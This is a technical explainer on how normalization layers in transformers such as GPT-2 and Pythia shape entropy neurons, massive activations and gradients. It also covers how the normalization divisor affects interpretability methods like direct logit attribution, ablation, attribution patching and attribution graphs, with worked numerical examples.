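Another possible cause is that scores tend to grow during training without a final normalization, which *Gated Removal of Normalization in Transformers Enables Stable Training and Efficient Inference* (2026) also describes. Baroni and colleagues' extra loss term may not fully prevent this growth.

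Entropy neurons may also matter less in larger models. Baroni and colleagues report in their forum post that the top three in GPT-2 XL had about a tenth of the effect of those in GPT-2 Small, and made the model more confident instead of less. A neuron could do this by cancelling a component that the unembedding ignores. For example, adding $(0,-4)$ to $(3,4)$ shortens the stream and raises the first token's score from 3 to 5.

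### Long vectors at the first token

GPT-2 also produces an unusually long vector at the first token of a text. In the versions of GPT-2 Medium that keep LayerNorm, Baroni and colleagues measured a jump in this vector's length from about 500 to 3,600 at the third attention layer. The vector shrinks again in the final layers. Without LayerNorm, its length stays between about 300 and 500 throughout, similar to the lengths at other tokens. The extra loss term encourages this, but the same change appeared in runs without it.

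In a pre-norm model, such a long vector does little harm because each layer reads only its direction, but its length makes that direction hard to change. A layer that adds a vector of length 100 can turn a vector of length 500 by up to 11.5 degrees, but one of length 3,600 by at most 1.6 degrees. Every later layer therefore receives almost the same input for the first token.

Attention heads can use such a stable vector as a default target. Sun and colleagues trace how it arises in newer models, where a few early MLPs produce huge activations when a token's vector lines up with a particular direction. After normalization, the keys of these tokens barely depend on the prompt, so a head can learn queries that match them.

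Attention heads can concentrate on the first token without relying on a long vector. Baroni and colleagues found that the share of heads giving that token at least 30% of their attention fell from 55.3% in the original GPT-2 Medium to 45.3% without LayerNorm. This is a modest drop given that the token's vector had become several times shorter, so most of these heads must be able to identify the token by something other than length. The DyT models support this, since at least one of them still concentrated attention on the first token without a large spike.

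### Large activations that shrink everything else

RMSNorm without gains always returns a vector of the same length, so its output carries no information about the length of its input. A model can still control the size of the components that later layers use by adding one that they don't use. For example, $(3,4,0)$ becomes $(0.6,0.8,0)$ after division by the norm. If the third entry is 12 instead, the norm is 13 and the result is $(0.23,0.31,0.92)$. A gain near zero can then remove the third entry, so the next layer receives the first two entries in their original proportions but at 38% of their previous size.

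Several papers from 2026 describe this effect. *Steering Video Diffusion Transformers with Massive Activations* (2026) shows it in video-generation models. Erasing a token's extreme activation made the layers' additions to the stream at that token stronger, and amplifying it made them weaker. Qiu and colleagues think outliers serve the same function in language models, which would explain the tiny gains on outlier coordinates.

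They also stopped the outliers from growing by capping activations in a 2-billion-parameter model, where they normally reached 6,000. A cap of 100 made training diverge, and a cap of 1,000 caused repeated loss spikes and left the final loss 0.006 higher. With a learned gate on attention, which removes most of the need for extreme values at the first token, the model trained even with a cap of 10, and its loss was only 0.003 higher. The title of their paper calls this kind of rescaling "essential", which fits the attention results better than it fits the outlier coordinates found at nearly every token.

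Other experiments gave the model a different way to control the scale. A learned multiplier for each coordinate just before RMSNorm lowered the largest activation from 2,800 to 640 and slightly improved the loss. The multipliers now did some of the scaling that the outliers had done. One coordinate, for example, had a multiplier of 7.19 before the division and a gain of 0.06 after it. A gate that multiplied the whole normalized vector by a single number reduced outliers about as much as one with a separate value for each coordinate. This is good evidence that the outliers help set the overall scale, because a single number can change only that. Qiu and colleagues leave open why models need to control the scale.

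*Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) also argues that large activations have a function. In models with 160 and 290 million parameters, a separate, protected channel held the answer that the model decodes. The large activations reappeared inside that channel, and pressure to keep the channel sparse made them stronger. This is weaker evidence than the gating experiments, because a side effect of training could also reappear in a new channel.

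The MLP, rather than the division, directly creates the large activations. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that removing the MLP from the layer where they become extreme made them fade in deeper layers, but removing only the RMSNorm before that MLP left them in place. In later normalizations, the large values increase the divisor, which shrinks the other activations.

### Large components and gradients

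A long vector also reduces the gradient passed back through RMSNorm during training. The derivative of RMSNorm contains the factor $\sqrt d/\|x\|$, so if a vector is ten times longer, the gradient is about ten times smaller. The first token receives gradients from every later token that attends to it, so this reduction could help keep training stable.

McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, tested whether the damping depends on the largest coordinate or on the vector's total length. They removed large coordinates one at a time and multiplied the size of the remaining gradient by the vector's root mean square. The product stayed between 0.89 and 0.95 whichever coordinate they removed, and removing the largest gave 0.94. The largest coordinate was only one contributor to the root mean square, which changed by about 5% without it.

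They also enlarged the activations of a 51-million-parameter model and let training continue. One run scaled up only the largest coordinate and another scaled up the 16 largest together, changing the root mean square by the same amount. Training removed 73% of the excess in the first run and 71% in the second, even though the first change had distorted the vector's direction 11 times as much. In this model, training seems to respond to the vector's total length, regardless of how it is distributed across the coordinates.

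### Why would the large component lie on an axis?

These effects depend only on the norm, so a large component would produce them equally well in any direction. The vectors $(3,4,12,0,0,0)$ and $(3,4,6,6,6,6)$ both have length 13. The large component lies on one axis in the first vector and is spread over four coordinates in the second, but it shrinks the 3 and the 4 and damps gradients as much in one vector as in the other. Rescaling can therefore explain why a model benefits from having one large direction, but not why that direction coincides with a coordinate axis.

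Something outside the division has to favour the axes, such as the per-coordinate gains or Adam. McClendon and colleagues found that Adam helps keep large coordinates large. The raw gradients on the weights that write to these coordinates were far too small to offset weight decay, but Adam rescales each weight's update separately, which made the updates large enough.

Which axis carries the large component seems to be an accident of training. In the 51-million-parameter model, coordinate 207 was the largest with one random seed and coordinate 263 with another. Three training runs of Pythia-410M had no top-three coordinates in common, although in the run that McClendon and colleagues followed closely, the eventual top three were in place after about 4,000 of 143,000 steps. But if only the norm mattered, the large component would usually point between the axes and spread over hundreds of coordinates,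 and in these runs it was concentrated on one to three.

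## How do analysts trace computation through a normalization layer?

To explain a prediction, analysts split the residual stream into the parts that different layers wrote and measure how much each part contributed. Folding does not remove the divisor, which depends on all the parts at once, so analysts usually freeze it at its value from a real run. The contributions then add up exactly, but this method leaves out any effect a component has by changing the divisor.

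### Freezing the scale

Write the stream as a sum $x = c_1 + \dots + c_k$, where each $c_i$ is the embedding or the output of one component, such as an attention head or an MLP. Let $s$ be the divisor, and let $w$ be the folded weights of a neuron or of one token's score. Apart from a bias, the value is

$$\frac{w\cdot x}{s} = \frac{w\cdot c_1}{s} + \dots + \frac{w\cdot c_k}{s}$$

With the divisor $s$ fixed at its value from one run, each term depends on only one component. The sum is exact for that run, but a term may not match the effect of removing its component, because the real model would then compute a new divisor.

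In the earlier example of a neuron with weights $w = (5,0)$ and plain division by the norm, the stream $(3,4)$ is the sum of one component's output $(3,0)$ and another's $(0,4)$. Their frozen contributions are 3 and 0, which add up to the true value of 3. Removing the second component would raise the value to 5, even though its frozen contribution of 0 suggests that it is irrelevant.

### What the true derivative includes

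Suppose we add a small vector $\delta$ to $x$. The length of $x$ changes by about $x\cdot\delta/\|x\|$, so the normalized vector changes by

$$\frac{\delta}{\|x\|} - \frac{x\,(x\cdot\delta)}{\|x\|^3}, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial x}\frac{x}{\|x\|} = \frac{1}{\|x\|}\left(I - \frac{xx^\top}{\|x\|^2}\right)$$

Freezing the scale keeps the first term and drops the second term, which accounts for the change in the divisor. If $\delta$ points along $x$, the two terms cancel and the derivative is zero, because lengthening a vector doesn't change its direction.

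The table compares three ways to measure a component's contribution to the value in the example. The derivative column multiplies the component by the derivative at $(3,4)$ and then by $w$. The last column is the value with the component minus the value without it.

| Component | Frozen scale | Derivative | Actual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 3 | 1.92 | 3 |
| (0, 4) | 0 | −1.92 | −2 |
| Sum of the two | 3 | 0 | 1 |
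| (1.5, 2), half of the stream | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |

Here, freezing misses the negative effect of $(0,4)$ and assigns an effect of 1.5 to half of the stream, even though removing that half would change nothing.

The derivative handles those two cases well, but its contributions always add up to zero, however we split the stream, because the derivative is zero in the direction of $x$. This is a serious problem for methods that distribute a score backwards through the network, since nothing is left to distribute after the first normalization layer they reach.

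### Direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution applies the frozen scale to the final normalization. It estimates how much a component's output adds to a token's score directly, without passing through later layers. With $w$ as the token's unembedding vector, the attribution (DLA) and the true direct effect (DE) are

$$\text{DLA}(c) = \frac{w\cdot c}{s}, \qquad \text{DE}(c) = \frac{w\cdot x}{s} - \frac{w\cdot (x-c)}{s'}$$

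where $s'$ is the divisor for the stream without $c$. Baroni and colleagues computed both for every attention head in GPT-2 Small, using the correct token's score on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. They divided the average error by the average size of the true effect.

| Version of GPT-2 Small | Error relative to the true effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 49% | 30% to 66% |
| Fine-tuned control with LayerNorm | 58% | 39% to 75% |
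| Without LayerNorm | 0% | 0% to 0% |

The intervals for the first two models overlap so much that I wouldn't conclude fine-tuning made attribution worse. The zero follows from the algebra, since $s$ and $s'$ are the same constant once normalization is removed.

An error of half the effect is surprisingly large, given that one head usually writes only a small part of the stream. If $z = w\cdot x/s$ is the token's score, rearranging the two definitions gives

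$$\text{DLA}(c) - \text{DE}(c) = \left(\frac{s}{s'} - 1\right)\big(z - \text{DLA}(c)\big)$$

So the error is the fractional change in scale multiplied by the score from everything else. Suppose a token's score is 15, a head contributes 0.3 of it, and removing the head makes $s/s'$ equal to 1.02. The error is $0.02 \times 14.7 = 0.294$, so a 2% change in the divisor cancels almost all of the head's contribution and leaves a true direct effect of only 0.006.

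The formula also shows that the error depends on the scores' zero point. Adding the same vector to every token's unembedding vector leaves the predictions unchanged, but it changes $z$ and therefore the error. Attributing the difference between two tokens' scores avoids this, because the added vector cancels. The 49% figure is for single scores, so it may not apply to studies that compare two candidate answers.

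The average is also weak evidence about whether attribution identifies the right heads. If freezing the scale caused a similar proportional error in the estimate for every head, their ranking would stay the same.

### When the divisor hides an ablation

Analysts often test a component by ablating it, which means replacing its output with zeros, an average, or its output on unrelated text. The model's score usually changes by less than the component's direct effect on it, because later parts of the model compensate. For example, if a head directly contributes 0.5 to the score but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the remaining 0.3 is called "self-repair".

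Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that the final normalization does some of the self-repair that follows when a head is ablated, though they had expected other heads and MLPs to do nearly all of it. If the head's output points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the residual stream, ablating it reduces the stream's norm. Normalization then divides by a smaller number, which amplifies everything that remains.

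They measured this for one head in Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where the head had the largest direct effect. The divisor shrank on 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text, on 99% when they used its average output, and on all of them when they used zeros. For another head, in the last layer, substituting zeros sometimes raised the correct token's score even though the head was contributing positively to it. In Pythia, attention and the MLP of the same layer run in parallel, so only the final normalization could have responded to this change.

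Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers. They capped each token's value between 0% and 100% to get this number, and they treat it as a sign that the mechanism exists, not as a precise measurement. They also give 30% as a share of all self-repair, which is a different quantity. The mechanism needs only the division, so it also applies to RMSNorm.

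They recommend freezing the normalization during ablations, or at least avoiding setting activations to zero. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) later found support for freezing in an experiment on detecting backup heads, which take over when the heads that normally do a job are ablated. Freezing the scale raised the chance that a real backup ranks above a head that isn't one from 0.941 to 0.983. The known backups kept 81% of their increase in activity, so they were responding to more than a change in the divisor. The average change for other heads dropped from about zero to slightly below it. Freezing the mean as well gave 0.978, and there is little reason to do so because mean subtraction is already linear.

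Freezing the divisor is the right choice here because the question is which heads take over. It would give the wrong number for how much worse the model would predict without a head, because the divisor's response is part of that effect.

### Attribution patching

Activation patching replaces a component's output on one prompt with its output on another and measures how the prediction changes. In a common test case, indirect object identification, the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and a second prompt swaps the names. Each patch requires its own forward pass, so testing thousands of components is slow.

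Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from a single backward pass. If a component's output is $a$ on the first prompt and $a'$ on the second, and $L$ is the difference between the two names' scores, the estimate is

$$(a' - a)\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial a}$$

This is accurate for small changes, but patching often makes large ones. For example, an analyst might patch the entire stream when it is $(3,0)$ and the value is again 5 times the first coordinate after division.

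| Stream after patching | Actual change | Estimate from the derivative | Estimate with frozen scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 3) | −5 | 0 | −5 |
| (6, 0) | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| (3, 4) | −2 | 0 | 0 |

The derivative is badly wrong in the first row. The value starts at its maximum, so a small turn hardly changes it, but a quarter turn reduces it to zero. Freezing the scale gives the correct answer because both streams have length 3. Freezing is exact for a single normalization layer whenever the patch doesn't change the stream's length.

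Neel Nanda, who proposed attribution patching, called LayerNorm "a particularly thorny nonlinearity" for this reason, so removing it should improve the estimates. Baroni and colleagues tested this on 480 prompts of the Mary-and-John kind, patching the residual stream before each block of GPT-2 Small, where attribution patching is known to do poorly. They summed the absolute errors over token positions and compared the totals for the model without LayerNorm and the fine-tuned control. Removing LayerNorm did not improve the estimates on average, with a mean improvement per layer of −0.026 and a standard deviation of 0.082 across layers.

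They conclude that other nonlinearities are probably the cause. Attention is one candidate. In *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) describe a head that divides its attention equally between two tokens carrying the same information. Suppressing either token's attention score doesn't change the output, because softmax moves the weight to the other token. The derivative with respect to each score is therefore zero, even though suppressing both would change the output, and removing normalization doesn't fix this.

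### Treating the scale as constant in the backward pass

Layer-wise relevance propagation is an older family of methods for explaining a network's output. It passes a score backwards through the network, dividing it at each layer among that layer's inputs and ideally keeping the total the same. Using the true derivative of a normalization layer would lose the entire score, so the method treats the divisor as a constant. This changes the gradients but not the forward pass.

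Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, put such rules into attribution patching. Their method, relevance patching, uses the same formula and the same number of passes, but replaces the gradient with one that follows these rules:

| Part of the model | What the backward pass treats as constant |
|---|---|
| LayerNorm or RMSNorm | the divisor |
| GELU or SiLU activation | the ratio of output to input |
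| Attention | the attention weights |
| Gated MLP, which multiplies two vectors | half of the product |

The last rule prevents double counting. If $x = 3$ feeds both factors of $x \cdot x$, the product is 9, but the gradient times $x$ is $6 \cdot 3 = 18$. Halving the gradient brings the result back to 9.

Both methods were compared with activation patching on 100 pairs of prompts in eight models, the largest with 7 billion parameters. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, switching from one method to the other raised the correlation with the true effects from 0.006 to 0.956. The gains were larger for MLP outputs and the residual stream than for attention outputs.

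This seems to contradict the null result in GPT-2 Small, since both groups removed the derivative of the divisor and only one of them saw an improvement. But the experiments differ in several ways:

- Relevance patching also changes the gradients of attention and of the activation function, which Baroni and colleagues left alone. (The rule for gated MLPs doesn't matter in GPT-2, which has none.) If those nonlinearities cause most of the error, both results are what we would expect.
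- The jump from 0.006 to 0.956 is for MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, and the null result is for the residual stream in GPT-2 Small. This can't be the whole explanation, because Jafari and colleagues also found better agreement for GPT-2 Small's residual stream.
- One group measured correlation and the other measured absolute error. A correlation ignores errors that scale all the estimates equally, but a few extreme values can ruin it. The first MLP in GPT-2 Small is known to produce poor estimates, and a similar layer in GPT-2 Large could account for much of the 0.006.
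- Relevance patching keeps the original model, whereas removing LayerNorm requires fine-tuning, which changes the true effects as well as the estimates.

I think the first difference matters most. The obvious test is to apply only the normalization rule to the original GPT-2 and see how much of the gain remains. Until someone runs it, the jump in correlation supports the whole set of rules, not specifically freezing the scale.

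A frozen scale may help to predict the results of activation patching, even though patching recomputes the scale. Swapping two names probably leaves the stream about as long as before, as the table of patched streams suggests, so freezing the scale would introduce little error. I expect freezing to work less well for zero ablations, which do change the stream's length.

Edin and colleagues come closer to isolating the normalization rule. Their method combines a frozen scale with halved gradients for products and a correction for softmax, and they removed one ingredient at a time. They tested this on a different task, ranking input words by importance, with five models and six datasets. One of their measures is whether the top-ranked words are enough to preserve the prediction, and another is how much the prediction changes when those words are deleted. Without the frozen scale, the first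 got worse in 29 of the 30 combinations of model and dataset. The second got worse in 22, stayed the same in two and improved in six, five of which were for Qwen-2.5 3B.

So freezing the divisor in the backward pass usually helps, at least when combined with the other two changes. Edin and colleagues expect it to help in tracing components inside a model too, because the gradients are the same. Their full method scores higher there, averaging 2.13 on a standard benchmark compared with 0.93 for ordinary attribution patching between components, but that comparison doesn't separate the effects of the three changes.

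Researchers still use the rules. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), for example, finds the components behind a behavior with relevance patching and treats normalization the same way.

### Attribution graphs

Attribution graphs extend the frozen scale to an entire model. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed them at Anthropic and applied them to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku. They first train a replacement for the MLPs, called a cross-layer transcoder, whose units are sparse features that people can often interpret. To explain one prediction, they then:

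1. run the model on the prompt and save its attention patterns and normalization denominators
2. replace the MLPs with the features, and add fixed corrections so that every activation matches the original
3. compute how each active feature affects later features and the next-token scores, with attention patterns and denominators held constant

The only nonlinear steps left are the features' activation functions. The edge from feature A to feature B is A's activation multiplied by the total weight of the linear paths between them. Each feature's value before its activation function is the sum of the edges into it, just as the contributions added up in the example at the start.

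Because the denominators are constants, the graph has no edges for effects that work through them. A feature that behaves like an entropy neuron, which lowers confidence by increasing the residual stream's norm, would have near-zero edges to all the scores. Pruning keeps the nodes with the most influence, so it might remove this feature. Attention patterns are also frozen, so the graph shows what information a head moved but not why the head attended to that token.

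Freezing the denominators can also hide why a model writes the same information at several layers. The residual stream's norm often grows with depth, so the fixed vector that an early layer wrote makes up a shrinking share of what later layers read. Ameisen and colleagues describe the suggestion that models use this to clear space, drowning out old information instead of deleting it. The model then has to write anything it still needs again, more strongly. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph that used a separate transcoder for each layer contained a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version merges such chains into one feature. Neither graph can show that other components made the repetition necessary by increasing the stream's norm.

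Ameisen and colleagues checked their graphs by changing features and comparing the effects in the replacement model and the original. One layer later, the two models' responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew over further layers. The errors were much larger in the sizes of the responses than in their directions. The researchers suspect that the missing denominators are the reason, which makes sense because a real denominator grows when a change lengthens the stream, and so limits the change's effect on later layers, while a frozen one doesn't. They didn't test this, but they could do so by freezing the denominators in both models, as they already did with the attention patterns, and measuring how much of the discrepancy disappears.

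These problems matter less for small changes. But in many of their experiments, Ameisen and colleagues had to push features well beyond their normal range to change the output, and a frozen denominator is least reliable for large changes.

### Does LayerNorm give each direction one meaning?

The division makes computation harder to trace, but one argument is that it also makes models easier to interpret. An MLP with ReLU neurons divides its input space into regions according to which neurons are on. Within a region, the MLP is linear apart from a constant. Moving outwards along one direction can cross from one region into another, so regions might carry meaning rather than directions.

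The forum post *Because of LayerNorm, Directions in GPT-2 MLP Layers are Monosemantic* points out that scaling the whole input vector before LayerNorm doesn't affect GPT-2's MLP, because LayerNorm removes the difference in length.

Take a neuron that computes $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 0.8)$. Without normalization, it is off for $(0.6, 0.8)$ and on for $(3,4)$, which is five times as long. With division by the norm, both inputs become $(0.6,0.8)$ and the neuron is off both times. (The neuron's bias is essential to the example. Without biases, every region is a cone, and scaling a vector never takes it out of its region anyway.)

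The argument is correct, but it applies to the direction of the entire stream. Analysts usually care about the direction of a single feature, which is one of many in the sum. The first reply to the post raises this objection, and the author agrees. With the same neuron, suppose a feature writes along the first axis and the rest of the stream lies along the second:

| Feature | Rest of the stream | First coordinate after division | Neuron |
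|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | (0, 0) | 1 | on |
| (3, 0) | (0, 4) | 0.6 | off |
| (6, 0) | (0, 4) | 0.83 | on |

The same feature falls into different regions depending on what else is in the residual stream, and doubling the feature moves the stream across a boundary between regions. The post suggests that researchers needn't worry about this when they scale up a direction. That is true only if they scale everything else in the stream by the same factor, but steering a model changes only the chosen direction.

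"Monosemantic" also has a narrow meaning in the post, namely that the MLP applies a single linear map, plus a constant, to all vectors in that direction. LayerNorm doesn't determine whether the direction stands for one concept that a person would recognize.

The post ends by warning that models without LayerNorm might be harder to interpret. I think this is partly right. In the normalization-free GPT-2 models, an MLP can respond differently to $(0.6,0.8)$ and $(3,4)$, which point in the same direction, so an analyst has to track length as well as direction. But the contributions to each neuron's input add up exactly, even after an intervention. Which matters more depends on whether the analyst is studying whole vectors or their parts. The reply suggests that the influence of other features might average out when many are active. The post proposes measuring how smoothly an MLP's output changes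 as its input turns from one direction to another, which would show how much the regions matter in practice.

### A procedure

For a pre-norm model, the following steps combine the frozen scale with a check on its errors.

1. Fold everything except the division into the neighbouring weights, and confirm in 32-bit numbers that the predictions haven't changed. Somani at first saw a large discrepancy after folding, which turned out to come from comparing the two versions in a 16-bit format.
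2. Run the prompt and save the divisor of every normalization layer at every token position. Models such as Gemma 3 also normalize what a layer writes, so splitting that layer's output into heads or neurons requires the output norm's divisor too.
3. Compute each component's contribution with the saved divisors. Together with the biases, the contributions should add up to the true value.
4. Ablate the components that seem important, and also any that write long vectors but seem to contribute nothing. Do this once with the saved divisors and once with recomputed ones.

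In an example with score weights $(5,0)$ and a stream of $(3,4)$ made up of three components, the saved divisor is 5 and the score is 3.

| Component | Contribution | Score without it, saved divisor | Score without it, recomputed divisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 | 1 | 1.21 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 2 | 2.24 |
| (0, 4) | 0 | 3 | 5 |

The last two columns are close for the first two components, so the frozen contributions describe their effects reasonably well. The third component acts entirely through the divisor, so its effect appears only in the recomputed column.

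Analysts can use the saved divisor to measure what a component wrote towards a token or neuron. To make a claim about what the model would do without the component, or with more of it, they have to recompute the divisor. In a real model, a change of only a few percent in the divisor can still matter, so they should multiply that percentage by the rest of the score and compare the result with the component's contribution.
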